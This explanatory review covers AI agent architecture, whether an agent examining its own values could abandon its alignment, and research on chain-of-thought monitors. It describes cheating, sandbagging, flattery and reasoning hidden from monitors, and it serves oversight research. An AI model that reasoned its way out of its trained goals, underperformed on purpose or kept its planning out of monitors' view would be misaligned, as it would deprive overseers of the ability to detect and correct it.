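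Developers built today's agents in the opposite order. They first train a language model to predict text, then surround it with software that carries out its commands, stores its memories and determines when it must stop. The paper calls the boundary between the learned model and this software the *Cartesian cut*, after Descartes's division between mind and body. Information about the software can reach the model only as text or something similar. This makes the agent easier to log and restrict, but useful information can be left out, and a small change in format can noticeably change the agent's behaviour.

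Consider a programming agent that keeps failing a test. The software could stop it after ten attempts, or the model could judge for itself when to give up. Anybody can read the software's rule and change the ten to a five. But ten attempts may be too many for a hopeless approach and too few for a promising one. A model could learn to tell the difference, though its developers might then have to retrain it to change its judgement. The paper describes three broad designs, which differ in where they put such decisions:

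| Design | What controls actions, memory and stopping | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded service | Mostly people and institutions | Gives advice without acting on it | People may rely on bad advice |
| Cartesian agent | The model and the software around it | Easy to build, log and restrict | Sensitive to details of the software |
| Integrated agent | Mostly the model | Can adapt to the results of its actions | Hard to restrict and audit |

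The paper predicts a drift towards integrated agents, as developers train models on the results of the models' own actions. Claude's adaptive thinking, which lets the model determine how much it reasons, is a small example. Even a fully integrated agent would only partly meet Bennett's standard, because its chips would still be fixed.

Two findings would weaken the case that designers face a trade-off. If agents with engineered controls worked reliably on long tasks, whatever the details of the software, developers would have less reason to move control into the model. And if auditors could check a model's judgement as easily as a written rule, moving control into the model would harm oversight less. Meta's experiment with a four-stage controller somewhat supports engineered control. But the model still made the decisions within each stage, so the experiment doesn't show how well fixed rules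 would have worked alone.

### When an agent examines its own goals

Good behaviour can be a trained response too. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud doesn't usually work out from first principles why fraud is wrong. Its alignment, the match between its behaviour and what its developers intended, is *reflective* if it would survive the assistant's serious examination of its own values, and *unreflective* if it might not. With most current methods, developers aim for unreflective alignment, which is easier to achieve because they don't have to get the agent's deepest values exactly right.

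One argument for expecting trouble starts with long tasks, where an agent has to learn when to step back from a failing approach. This skill is useful for failed proofs, missing files and much else, so it should generalise widely. Ideally, the agent's rule is to step back exactly when doing so would change what it does next. Examining its values would meet that condition if it led the agent to stop behaving well. An agent that has learned the rule in its most general form would therefore apply it to its highest goals too.

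The argument depends on four claims: long tasks require the skill, the skill generalises, it extends to the agent's values, and examining those values makes the agent behave worse. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. The last claim seems the weakest. People sometimes reach extreme conclusions when they try to reconcile conflicting moral intuitions, but an AI's goals may not conflict in the same way. Some people who accept the first three claims expect a different problem, which is that the agent will meet cases its training didn't cover and its goals will turn out to mean something its developers didn't intend.

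People are also a counterexample to the idea that skill at changing tactics extends to values. Many are good at changing tactics but spend years in a career they would leave if they thought about it. One answer is that careers seldom fail outright, while difficult research fails constantly, and each failure is a reason to reconsider the aim behind the failed attempt. An AI doing such research might therefore question its goals more often than most people do.

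An agent built on a language model may start by treating the user's request as its highest goal, then notice that it follows requests only because of its training and ask what that training was for. Training on long tasks discourages this questioning by penalising an agent for pursuing something else, but also encourages it by rewarding careful thought about what a goal means. Training also stops correcting a fault once the fault no longer appears, so the agent may learn to resist the fault only just enough for the situations that training covered. The agent can reason its way beyond those situations by imagining others, such as what its goals would imply if it ran the world.

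One reply is that an agent can think about a goal without being able to change it. A woman can ask why she gets thirsty and still be thirsty afterwards, and following instructions may be just as basic to a language model. The usual counterexample is a hunger striker, who still feels hungry but acts on a goal she adopted by reasoning, so reasoning can override a drive without removing it. We can't tell from either comparison how often reasoning would override a drive in an AI.

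Even if it happened on only one task in a million, a company running ten million tasks a day would see it ten times a day. Most of these episodes would probably end with the task, but an agent with long-term memory could keep its conclusion. Researchers can already test parts of the argument by copying an agent in the middle of a long task, telling one copy to reconsider its approach, and seeing whether the two then act differently. If they do, the other copy should have reconsidered too. Repeating the test with subgoals, and then with the task itself, would show how far up the agent's hierarchy of goals this skill extends.

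Preventing all such reflection would make it harder for an agent to catch mistakes like the travel agent's outdated bookings, which it could find by asking what its habits are for.

### Unfamiliar biases

A trained response can also be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with goals. In *Biased AI heuistics*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a very capable system full of rules of thumb that no person uses. It might change its mind too quickly, but only on some subjects and for some kinds of evidence. People understand human biases fairly well, and they can analyse an ideally rational agent. A system that is neither humanlike nor ideally rational could be hard to predict even if it performed very well.

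One reply was that rules of thumb are easier to calculate than ideal behaviour, so they should also be easier for an outsider to predict. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but thought it would depend on how the system was built. For example, anyone with a copy of a chess network like the one Ruoss and colleagues trained can predict its move in a given position by running it, which takes a fraction of a second. But that doesn't reveal which positions, out of an astronomical number, it will misjudge. Another reply was that people also manage despite their biases. Armstrong's concern, though, was that the system would be competent and its makers would find it harder to ensure that it behaved well.

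### What overseers can learn from written reasoning

Developers increasingly use a second model, called a monitor, to read a system's written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a system's behaviour, and measures it with 13 tests. In some, the question contained a planted hint, and the monitor had to tell when the hint had changed the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the method a model had used or predict whether the model had cheated.

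Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every test, reading the reasoning worked much better than seeing only the actions and answers. OpenAI also trained a series of models whose initial training computation ranged over a factor of 100. A smaller model at a high effort setting could often nearly match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. Larger models can do more work within each pass, where a monitor can't read it. The smaller model needed more computation to answer and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this extra computation and lost ability a *monitorability tax*.

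This changes when thinking is worthwhile. Suppose extra reasoning costs 10 cents and improves the answer by an expected 4 cents. The usual rule is that the model should answer at once. But if the written record of that reasoning also raises the chance of preventing a $100 loss by one in 1,000, it is worth another 10 cents. The total expected benefit is then 14 cents, so the model should write out the reasoning. An agent that counts only the improvement in its own choice will write less than its overseers need.

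The comparison has limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend. OpenAI measured ability mainly on mathematics, science and programming, and didn't account for the longer wait for an answer. Two large training runs that rewarded good answers did little harm to monitorability, but much larger runs might do more.

OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done, such as whether it had used a hint. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned little. The reasoning it wrote before answering these questions was more revealing than its answers. Overseers can reserve the questions for cases that look suspicious, so the model doesn't have to reason at length on every request.

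A monitor can still follow a model's work when steps are missing if it can fill them in itself. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 times 2 is 4. The paper also corrects a flaw in earlier tests, which had seemed to show that a model's deliberate underperformance became harder to detect late in training. On many questions, the model wasn't underperforming, and chance differences between small samples had made it look as if it was. The corrected tests use one part of the sample to choose questions and the rest to measure monitorability. This leaves too few valid questions from late in training to tell whether monitorability fell.

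A model's written reasoning steps seem to influence its answer more when the task is hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by a 9-billion-parameter model, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was then wrong 3.9% of the time on primary-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The kind of mistake wasn't the main reason for the increase, since numerical mistakes led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on a set of harder arithmetic problems. A model trained specifically to reason was less affected by the mistakes.

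Jia and Mu seem to go too far in concluding that written reasoning on easy tasks provides no information because the model ignores it. When a planted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have corrected it without writing the correction down, and the measured share of cases in which the model ignored the mistake depended heavily on the grader's instructions. The results on hard tasks also matter for delegation, because a wrong step could come from a tool or a helper model and affect the final answer.

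A monitor can fill in small gaps in written reasoning more easily than large ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that training can't compress the reasoning for a truly step-by-step task into a few tokens. It also finds that when a written chain skips a long stretch of such work, no simple check can grade the missing part without redoing it. A monitor can easily fill in 2 times 2, but it may not be able to fill in what GPT-6 Astra works out silently, which on some mathematics problems would take a person half an hour.

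The length of these silent chains therefore matters for safety. If a model can reason only briefly without writing, it has to write out any long and complicated plan, including a harmful one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) expects models that can reason at length without text to be much harder to monitor, and urges companies to track this ability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested looped models, the type Astra is reported to be. With more loops, monitorability fell on three of eight tasks and stayed about the same on the other five.

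A model's written reasoning is least useful to overseers when the misbehaviour requires no reasoning. OpenAI's models were generally easy to monitor, but they did very badly on one test of whether a monitor could spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user. Flattery may be a trained response that leaves little reasoning to read. For such behaviour, overseers can learn more by changing the situation and watching how the system responds, or by checking random cases as in the travel example.

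People outside the developers often can't read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed companies' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic also offered summaries, and some of its models left the reasoning out unless the customer changed a setting. A customer who delegates work to such a model may have to judge its reasoning from a summary that a model wrote.
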